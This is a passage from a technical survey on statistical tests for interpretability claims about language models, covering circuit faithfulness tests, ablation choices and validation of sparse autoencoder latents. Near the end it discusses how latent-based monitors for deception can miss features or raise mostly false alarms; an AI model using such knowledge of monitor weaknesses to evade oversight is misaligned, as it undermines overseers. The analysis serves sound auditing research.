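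Two of the six circuits are in models compiled with Tracr, a program that translates a short algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. One of these models reverses a sequence, and the other computes what share of the tokens are the letter x. Researchers found the other four circuits in trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a sequence that has occurred before. For example, it predicts "ley" after "Durs" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

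For the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring circuits, Shi and colleagues filled the edges outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt. For the induction circuit, they used zeros, as its discoverers had.

### Three strict tests

A perfect circuit would perform the task as well as the full model does. Removing it would eliminate the model's ability to do the task, and every edge in it would matter. Each strict test uses one of these properties as its null hypothesis, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis.

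The equivalence test compares the circuit and the model prompt by prompt. If they are equally good, each should get the better score on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit gets the better score on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts, and the test statistic is the distance between its observed share and 50 per cent. The reference distribution is binomial with a success probability of 0.6, the upper end of that range.

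The independence test removes the circuit from the model and scores what is left, called the complement, on each prompt. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the complement should score no better on prompts where the full model scores well than on other prompts. The null hypothesis is therefore that the complement's scores are independent of the full model's. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect both linear and non-linear relations. Shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts gives the statistic's reference distribution.

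The minimality test looks for edges that do nothing. For each edge, the statistic is the average change in the circuit's score when that edge is removed. To judge whether a change is large, Shi and colleagues needed edges known to be useless, so they made some:

1. Add a random path from input to output, with at least one new edge, to the circuit. The result is an inflated circuit.
2. Remove one of the new edges at random, and measure how much the score changes.
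3. Repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than, or 1,000 times for the other circuits.

The null hypothesis for each edge of the original circuit is that removing it has a larger effect than removing more than 90 per cent of the added edges. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, the circuit is not minimal. The method assumes that a randomly added path contributes nothing.

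| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts on which the circuit beat the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, share of x | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Compiled, reversal | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

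The compiled circuits' success is some evidence that the tests work, except for the equivalence test. That test counts how often a circuit outperforms its model, so it would reject the compiled circuits, whose outputs are identical to their models'. Shi and colleagues left them out of the test and treated them as equivalent by design. The docstring circuit's only pass is also doubtful. It passes the minimality test in the main text but fails it in an appendix, where fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones.

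Shi and colleagues also removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth in the IOI circuit, before faithfulness suffered. IOI's faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed edges, because some of its heads push the model away from the right answer.

### Two comparisons with random circuits

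The other two tests are more flexible because they compare the circuit with random ones instead of an ideal. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by taking random walks through the model from input to output and collecting the edges until they had at least k. This guarantees that the circuit connects the prompt to the answer. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison.

The null hypothesis in the sufficiency test is that the candidate beats fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits on faithfulness. The candidate is compared with 100 random circuits and must beat at least 96 of them to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Even if it beats all 100, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would beat at least about 97 per cent of such circuits.

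The partial necessity test is similar, but compares the damage from removing each circuit. The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90 per cent of the time. The random circuits can come from the whole model or from the complement, which tests whether the candidate's edges matter more than the others.

In these tests, a circuit passes when the null hypothesis is rejected. The discovered circuits did much better here. All four passed the partial necessity test against circuits drawn from the complement, and all but the docstring circuit passed it against circuits drawn from the whole model. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30 per cent.

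The 90 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, it will miss about 100 edges of a 1,000-edge circuit and has almost no chance of containing the whole circuit. For a 20-edge circuit, that chance is 12 per cent. A large circuit can therefore keep its advantage over bigger random circuits simply because they are unlikely to contain it. Shi and colleagues allowed for this by also calculating how often a random circuit contained the candidate. By that comparison, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, although their sufficiency results were similar.

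The p-values in both tests account for the random choice of circuits, but not for the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much a circuit's faithfulness can change when only the test prompts are redrawn. With 200 prompts, the median estimate was 5.6 percentage points. A circuit that narrowly beats random circuits on one set of prompts may therefore not beat them on another, even if its p-value is very small.

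### Passing because the test is weak

An auditor who wants a circuit to pass the strict tests has an incentive to collect little data. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 30 per cent of all possible prompts, well outside the permitted range. It would pass the equivalence test about 89 per cent of the time with 20 prompts, but only about 10 per cent with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

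The independence results show the same problem. Greater-Than failed with a reported HSIC of 0.000, while induction passed with 0.001. These values aren't strictly comparable across tasks, but they show that a tiny dependence can be statistically significant when a larger one isn't. Induction's data set had only 40 sequences. If each gave one score, even an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. Induction's pass is therefore consistent with independence but doesn't come close to proving it.

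An auditor can fix this in the equivalence test by reversing the hypotheses. The null would be that the circuit's share of wins is outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent, and the circuit would pass only if the data ruled this out. More data would then make a good circuit more likely to pass instead of less likely. A circuit whose true share is exactly 50 per cent would need about 214 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

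Even a convincing pass would not show that the circuit's scores are close to the full model's, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher and ignores by how much. A circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass, while one that always scores a thousandth lower would fail.

The Bonferroni correction also makes a circuit more likely to pass the minimality test, because a discovery in this test is a finding that an edge is unnecessary. In practice the correction makes little difference, because it is easy to generate many reference edges. With 10,000 of them, an uncorrected test counts an edge as unnecessary if its effect is larger than that of fewer than about 89.5 per cent of the reference edges. Correcting for 1,000 edges lowers this threshold to about 88.8 per cent.

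The choice of reference edges matters more. In the docstring circuit, removing an added edge changed almost nothing, so an original edge could rank above 90 per cent of the added edges even if its own effect was negligible. Shi and colleagues say this is why they could remove some docstring edges without loss even though the circuit had passed.

### Edges that matter only together

The minimality test removes one edge at a time. Suppose one edge pushes the output in the wrong direction and another cancels it. Removing either one alone changes the result, so both seem necessary, but removing both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A locally minimal circuit breaks if any single component is removed, which is roughly what Shi and colleagues test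 for. The strongest grade, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit works.

Proving this by brute force means checking every subset, which is possible only for tiny circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses additional training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Nineteen of the resulting circuits were small enough to test every subset, 5,952 in total. However, the extra training changes the model, so an auditor studying the original model can't assume that it already contained the condensed circuit.

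Testing components one at a time can also miss backups, which do little until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in IOI. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 to 0.75 (0.5 is guessing) at separating backups from other heads, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounted for other ablations scored 0.94 to 0.97.

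### Random circuits are a low bar

The comparison with random circuits is the easiest of the five tests to adopt, and later papers have used versions of it. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that random circuits gave the right answers a probability of only 0.045 to 0.081 in three language models, and takes this as support for the circuits it found. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This test was even easier to pass than Shi and colleagues' version, because the edges in the random sets didn't have to form paths from input to output.

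The result rules out little beyond a search that returns arbitrary edges. Suppose a search picks the best of a million worthless circuits, and the auditor compares it with 100 more from the same pool on the same prompts. The winner will beat all 100 with probability 1,000,000/1,000,100, or 99.99 per cent. Testing on new prompts would remove the winner's lucky advantage, but it can't show whether the circuit is better than what the same search finds when no mechanism exists.

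That requires repeating the search on a null model, as in the black-box correction described earlier. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this for sets of attention heads in Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and asked the model to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was right. They measured how the model's preference changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for the heads responsible. They ranked all 384 heads, tested the top 192 individually, kept 48, and then built a set of up to 12 by adding whichever head helped most.

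For the null runs, they paired each prompt containing 50 Bs with one containing 150 and swapped the two labels in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. They then repeated the whole search, starting from the ranking. None of the 99 null runs scored as well as the real one, so the p-value was 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 runs. They could run this test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, because the other three each produced only one distinct pair of prompts.

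This corrects for the search, but the null model removes too much of the effect itself. After the swaps, the two groups of prompts hardly differ, so any set of heads has almost no effect left to explain, and its score can't exceed the size of that effect. With 96 pairs, the shuffled effect would typically be about a tenth of the real one and rarely more than 30 per cent of it. A set of heads that explained only a third of the real effect would probably have passed too. Passing the test is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to a real effect, but weak evidence that they are the main ones. Li and colleagues state that rejecting the null doesn't prove the mechanism is unique.

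A harder test would keep the behaviour intact and check whether other parts of the model explain it equally well. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) partly does this. It compares the damage from removing a circuit's top 20 edges with the damage from removing other sets of 20, all drawn from edges ranked between 21st and 200th. In every model, removing the top 20 did more damage than removing any of the other sets, which included blocks of neighbouring ranks and 100 sampled sets. These sets are a stronger comparison than random edges from the whole graph. An auditor could go further and rerun the full search with the candidate circuit's edges excluded, to see whether it finds an equally faithful circuit of the same size.

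### When removing everything does less damage

When Shi and colleagues enlarged the random circuits in the partial necessity test, they found that for IOI and Greater-Than, strangely, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

With corrupted activations, knocking out the whole model means running it normally on the corrupted prompt. In IOI, that prompt contains other names, so the original two should get similar logits, and the difference between them should fall from 3.56 to around zero. Knocking out only the circuit leaves the other components still processing the original names. If their output raises the wrong name's logit above the right one's, the difference becomes negative, which is even further from 3.56. This may not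 be the full explanation, but it shows how a partial knockout can do more "damage" than a complete one. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

*Query Circuits* (2025) removed circuits found by different methods and scored what remained of the model. The scores were uniformly low, even though the circuits clearly differed in quality. The paper takes the low scores as evidence that the circuits are necessary, but a test that good and poor circuits pass equally can't help an auditor choose between them.

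Faithfulness scores can also mislead. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a control set of heads in Llama-3B kept 69.9 per cent of the model's accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, and on several languages it was more faithful than the proposed circuit. Yet removing the control set lowered accuracy by only 5.6 per cent. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that had been interfering.

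### How the ablation method changes faithfulness

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The differences included whether the ablation replaced whole components or single edges, what values it put in, and whether it applied at every token position.

Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit. The original 87 per cent came from replacing whole heads with average activations at specific token positions. Replacing edges instead gave higher scores, while replacing activations at every position gave lower ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which replaced edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent, which means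 the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 200 per cent on one prompt and 80 per cent on the other, which average 140 per cent. The original study averaged first, which gave the lower score for IOI.

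Scores for individual prompts also varied widely. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. An auditor who cares about rare failures should look at the whole distribution, because a certified interval for the average recovery wouldn't reveal them.

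The choice of ablation method can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues show this in the compiled model that computes the share of x. One of its edges carries each token's position to an attention head. This information is the same for every prompt of a given length, so the edge looks unnecessary when its activations are replaced with those from another prompt, whereas replacing them with zeros destroys the information and makes the edge essential. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched with activations from other prompts, so their algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

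The right method therefore depends on the claim. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if the question is only which name it outputs. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages. A method that gives better scores isn't necessarily better. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching made good scores much easier to reach than averages did, but the resulting circuits were less satisfactory as explanations.

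### Choosing between two circuits

A score that depends on the method might still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* using pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They measured behaviour on another 100 prompts, mostly by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit scored worse on behaviour.

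When both measurements used activations from other prompts, ranking circuits by faithfulness gave the wrong order for between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs from four search methods on language-model tasks. The average loss was small, about one to two percentage points of behaviour. On 100 prompts, that is one or two answers, so chance may explain many of these misrankings.

The problem was much worse when the ablation methods differed. For random variations of the Greater-Than circuit, switching the faithfulness measurement to zero ablation raised misranking from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, and the preferred circuit behaved worse by 25.5 points on average. This is a serious warning for anyone who selects circuits with zero ablation. But the behaviour measurement still used activations from other prompts, so part of the disagreement may arise because the circuit must perform a different task under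 each method, as Miller and colleagues found.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion", in which a circuit's components receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted a success only if the same restoration also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs, and for 60 of them restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough. These corrections show that rankings can depend on a few outside signals. The evidence that distortion causes the errors would be stronger with a null comparison, such as how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

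## From a significant feature to its causal role and its label

A latent that passes a corrected test differs in activity between failures and successes. Auditors usually also want to claim that the latent helps cause the failures and that its label describes what it responds to. Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked both claims for the "keys" latent in GPT-2 small, mentioned earlier, and neither held up.

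### The "keys" latent

The experiment used 300 IOI prompts generated from lists of names, places and eight objects, including "a drink", "a book" and "the keys". The model failed on 61 prompts. After a Holm correction, 146 latents in a layer-8 SAE differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest, latent 17,491, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. Its label in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, is about cryptographic keys and has a score of 96 out of 100.

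This suggests that GPT-2 small confuses household keys with cryptographic ones, and that the confusion disrupts its tracking of who receives what. Moghadasi and Ghaderi started with this explanation themselves. But the latent was practically silent unless the object was "the keys":

| Object | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Any of the other seven | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

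The word "keys" has a real effect, which is surprising because researchers had treated the eight objects as interchangeable. It is much less clear whether the latent contributes to that effect. The audit averaged activity over the last three tokens of each prompt. In a prompt ending "gave the keys to", those tokens include "keys", so any latent that detects the word would also appear to detect failure.

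Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three controls. When they ablated the latent, accuracy on the 45 keys prompts fell from three right answers (6.7 per cent) to two (4.4 per cent). If the latent had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen.

They also trained classifiers to predict failure and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random failure above a random success. Latent 17,491 alone scored 0.839. A classifier that only checked whether the prompt contained "keys" would score (42/61 + 236/239)/2, or 0.838, so the latent gives the auditor almost no information beyond whether the word is present. The top 100 latents scored 0.927 and the 768 raw activations scored 0.929, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but did not make failures easier to predict.

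Finally, they repeated the audit on prompts from four other random seeds. The model failed on at least 75 per cent of keys prompts every time, but latent 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. The latents that replaced it were all among the original top five, with differences between failures and successes of 2.78 to 2.90 standard deviations, compared with 2.93 for latent 17,491. These nearly tied latents probably all respond to the same prompts, so which one ranks first matters little.

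### Comparing prompts with the same object

The auditor can remove the effect of the object by comparing failures with successes only among prompts that share it. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this for all the groups at once. Suppose group i has n_i prompts, of which a share γ_i fail, and the latent is active on x_i of them, including a_i failures. If activity and failure are unrelated within the group, the expected number of failures among the active prompts is γ_i x_i. The test adds up the differences from these expected numbers:

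T = [Σ(a_i − γ_i x_i)]² / Σ γ_i(1 − γ_i)x_i(1 − x_i/n_i)

When the null hypothesis is true and the groups are large, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the p-value.

Suppose the prompts are split into two groups, the 45 keys prompts and the other 255. A latent is active on 40 keys prompts, 37 of them failures, and on 20 others, two of them failures. If the auditor ignores the groups, 39 failures among 60 active prompts give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But the expected number of failures, calculated within each group, is 37.3 + 1.5 = 38.8, so T is only 0.02, the p-value is 0.89, and the object explains the whole association.

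If ten of the 20 other prompts had been failures, the latent would have passed, with a T of 43 and a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. That p-value is far too small, because the chi-squared approximation is inaccurate with so few failures outside the keys group. An exact calculation gives about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which still narrowly passes a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 latents. Shuffling the failure labels within each group, as described earlier, is safer when groups are small.

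T is undefined for latent 17,491 itself. The latent is active on every keys prompt and no others, so both sums are zero and T is 0/0. No statistical test can separate the latent from the word in this data. The auditor needs prompts in which one appears without the other, or an intervention.

Pattern miners use the same test for itemsets. Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues (2015), in *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data*, combined it with Tarone's argument about untestable patterns, but found that rarer patterns are then not always harder to test. A latent that is active on five non-keys prompts can reach a T of 63 if all five are failures. If it is also active on ten keys prompts, it can reach only 34, because nearly all keys prompts fail anyway and activity on them adds mostly noise. An algorithm therefore can't discard all the larger itemsets that contain an untestable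 one. Their algorithm, FastCMH, calculates the smallest p-value that any of these larger itemsets could reach, and skips them only if even that p-value is too high. The calculation takes time of order K log K for K groups, whereas a direct approach takes time exponential in K.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a simpler method and removed the keys prompts. Only five latents remained significant, down from 146. Some of the drop is due to lost statistical power, since only 19 failures were left, but it suggests that most of the original list described one word.

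### Latents that match a concept but never activate

Latent 17,491 at least responds to something in the prompts, but a latent that an auditor picks by its direction may not. Suppose a probe gives the auditor a direction for deception, and one latent's decoder direction is almost identical. The encoder determines whether that latent is active, and it may not match the decoder.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model and matched each of the 22 features with the latent closest to it in direction, ignoring the sign. A match counted if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal called it causally inert if the latent was never active in 500 samples that contained only that feature. A smaller test on GPT-2 small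 used example prompts for 83 concepts and a looser cut-off of 0.5:

| SAE | Matches above the cut-off | Inert matches |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, well trained | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Toy model, degraded | 18 of 22 | 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 83 | 1 |

The paper's abstract puts the inert share much higher, at up to 77 per cent of the features that pass the cut-off in a degraded SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 best matches were inert, but only one of those 17 had passed the cut-off. The rate in GPT-2 small is very uncertain, since one in seven is compatible with a true rate from below 1 to 58 per cent.

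The explanation for the inert matches is more useful than the rates. In all five toy cases in the table, two features pointed in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE learned one latent for that axis. Because the SAE can't produce negative latent values, the latent was active for one feature and inactive for the other, although its direction matched both almost perfectly. One such latent was active in every sample of feature 1 and in none of feature 8. When Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose strongly.

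Such a latent works well for steering the model but is useless for monitoring it. An auditor who watched it for signs of feature 8 would see nothing and might conclude that the feature was absent. Recording the latent's activity on a few hundred examples of the concept would expose the problem, and takes one pass through the model.

### Removing latents that stand for one token

Ablating a single latent can have a measurable effect, although the "keys" result might suggest that it rarely does. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents whose direction points towards a single token, so that ablating one should lower that token's logit. They measured this fall in six models and compared it with the effect of ablating other latents of similar activity. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the fall was significantly larger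 in 178 of 208 layers.

Each of these tests compares a whole group of latents with a control group, so a significant layer can still contain many latents that do very little. The size of the effect depended on the kind of token:

| Kind of token | Average change in its logit | Latents that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
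| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Ordinary nouns | −0.063 | 13% |

A fall of 0.063 lowers the odds of a token by about 6 per cent. Ordinary nouns make up about half of the latents, so for most of these latents "causally necessary" means a small change in those odds.

The effects were also larger in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. The measure may explain part of this difference, because logits concern the next token, while a latent in an early layer mostly registers the current one. Cho and colleagues found that ablations in early layers disrupted later layers more, so a small change in the logit doesn't mean an early latent is unimportant.

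The paper also reports that latents from LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs, are locally redundant. After ablation, 96 to 98 per cent of the target tokens kept a rank within twice the original, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for most SAEs from another collection, GemmaScope. The paper takes this as a sign that other latents compensate, but the rank would also hold steady if the ablated latent had little effect to begin with. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the SAEs from that of the models, because the LlamaScope SAEs were used on Llama-based models and the GemmaScope ones on Gemma models. An auditor can still safely conclude that one SAE's ablation results may not carry over to another.

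### When ablation hides an effect

An ablation can fail to change the output because another part of the model takes over, as happened when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and ablating it makes a backup head add 1.8 more than usual. The logit difference then falls by only 0.2. That drop is the effect of removing the head, but the head's contribution in the intact model is 2.0. An auditor can measure that contribution by holding the backup head at its usual activation during the ablation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to evidence of such backups in large language models too.

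Split latents cause the same problem even when there is no backup. If four latents carry the information that the object is "keys", removing one leaves the other three in place. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, avoids ablation for this reason. It adds and subtracts each latent's direction in the stream to see which behaviour the direction promotes and which it suppresses. This works even if other latents carry the same signal, but it can push the activations to values that never normally occur. The test therefore shows effects that a direction can have, which may differ from its effects in normal use.

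The failed ablation of latent 17,491 rules out only the simple account in which this latent alone makes the model fail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave open the possibility that several latents act together, or that the damage happens before layer 8. They also recorded only whether the answer was right, so accuracy would not have changed even if the ablation had moved all 42 failures halfway towards the right name. A better test would jointly ablate all the latents that respond to "keys" and measure the logit difference.

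### When patching creates an effect

Makelov and colleagues' main result concerns the opposite error, in which an intervention works even though the model doesn't normally use what the researcher changed. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The first and third units hold x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it doesn't depend on the first.

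Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. In the unpatched run these units add up to 1, and in the source run they add up to 5. The patch has to raise the total by 4, and it divides the increase equally between the two:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
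| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

After the patch, the output is exactly what it would be if the direction carried x. But the patch takes its information from a unit that has no effect on the output and acts through another that is normally inactive, so neither unit affects the output when the network runs unpatched. Testing on new inputs wouldn't reveal this, because the patch works for every pair of inputs.

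Transformers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units and writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising how well patching it changes the model's answer. They looked for a direction in one MLP layer that encodes which of the two IOI names came first:

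| What they patched | Average reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |

Patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, which slightly helped the model instead. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores also eliminated most of the effect. By contrast, a direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the model's preference, and kept most of its effect in a similar check. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching directions in general, and they consider it safer in the residual stream.

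In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information, and that the proposed check can reject good directions. Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which carries x. When they patch along only the part of its direction that can affect the output, they get 1.8 instead of 5.

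That calculation is wrong because the remaining vector has length less than one, which shrinks the patch. With a vector of length one, the three units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes the check. The misleading direction also passes, because only one hidden direction can affect the output of a single-output network. The toy network is too simple for the check to distinguish the two, so the argument has to rely on the IOI results.

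On IOI, Wu and colleagues found that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of trials, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction can look large when the model barely preferred the right name to start with. That is a fair warning in general, but GPT-2 small strongly prefers the right name on this task. Reducing the average logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. An effect of that size needs an explanation even if the answer stays the same.

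Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may have learned only to return one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts.

The disagreement over the word matters less to an auditor than whether the model uses the direction. A successful patch is evidence that changing the direction can control the output, but to claim that the model uses it, the auditor also has to show that the direction's normal variation affects the output. An easy check is to patch the whole component. If patching the direction alone has a much larger effect, that is a warning sign that the model may not normally use it.

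### The label as another hypothesis

The texts on which a latent is most active aren't evidence for its label, because whoever wrote the label had already seen them. In the IOI audit, latent 10,036 was more active on successes. Its label concerns providing or offering something to others, which would suit a task about giving, but "prepositions of direction" would fit just as well, since the tokens that activate the latent most include "to", "unto" and "onto".

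Choosing the best of several labels makes the problem worse. Suppose a language model proposes ten labels, none better than a coin flip at predicting activity, and the auditor scores each on 20 texts. If the scores are independent, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one label gets 14 or more right. The auditor should therefore score the winning label again on texts that were not used to write or choose it.

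The choice of test texts matters as much as their number. The label "cryptographic keys" will score well, even if it is too broad, when the negative examples are recipes and football reports. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that machine-written labels tend to be too broad. They proposed testing labels on close negatives, sentences that resemble those that activate the latent but do not activate it themselves. A label that also fits these sentences is too broad. For example, "cryptographic keys" would be too broad if the latent activated on private keys but not on public ones.

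A label can also be too narrow. The IOI prompts show that latent 17,491 responds to keys unrelated to cryptography, and close negatives alone wouldn't reveal this. To find such cases, the auditor has to read texts from the latent's whole range of activity, including weak activations.

Another way to test a latent's label is to change the text and check whether the latent's activation still matches the label. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by comparing text that reasons step by step with text that doesn't. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) warns that latents chosen this way may respond to cue words such as "therefore". It tests for this by inserting such words into text that contains no reasoning. If the latent becomes active, the label "reasoning" is in doubt. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features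 in Language Models?*, adds counterexamples written with the help of a language model.

Attention complicates this further, because a latent may be active on one token in response to another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes the same problem in image models, where a latent is often most active on a patch that didn't cause the activity. The paper traces the cause with attribution methods, and the resulting maps often differ from maps of activity alone.

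An automatic label can miss even a simple pattern. Cho and colleagues selected 364 latents in GPT-2 small that were each dominated by a single word, and only 64 per cent of their labels contained that word. The check is strict, since a label such as "days of the week" would fail for a latent that responds to "Tuesday". But an auditor who searched the labels for these words would have missed about a third of the latents.

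### An accurate label that is usually wrong

Many labels that matter to an auditor describe rare things, and then a good score can be badly misleading. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" is active on 90 per cent of texts that involve deception and on 5 per cent of other texts. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the label predicts activity correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary texts involves deception. In 100,000 texts, the numbers are:

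| | Texts | Latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 100 | 90 |
| No deception | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 texts that activate the latent (1.8 per cent) involve deception. About 98 of every 100 alarms from a monitor based on this latent would therefore be false.

For the label to be right even half the time, the latent could be active on at most 0.09 per cent of texts without deception. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 3,300 such texts, chosen at random, and finding that none activate the latent. Testing texts that resemble deception, such as fiction or jokes, would probably reveal mistakes much faster, but these are harder cases than ordinary text, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the error rate in use. A more direct method is to draw 100 texts at random from all those that activate the latent, rather than the 100 that activate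 it most strongly, and count how many fit the label.

### Testing many labelled hypotheses at once

Social scientists face the same problem when they use latents to find out how two groups of texts differ. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, applied the k-FWER method described earlier to 1,033 survey answers. Participants had seen one of two versions of a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and explained why they thought the person had joined. Carlson tested whether each of 12,005 latents differed between the two groups. Controlling the ordinary FWER (k = 1) gave two discoveries, both with labels about articles. Using k = 5 gave 11, and we can be 95 per cent confident that at most four of them are false.

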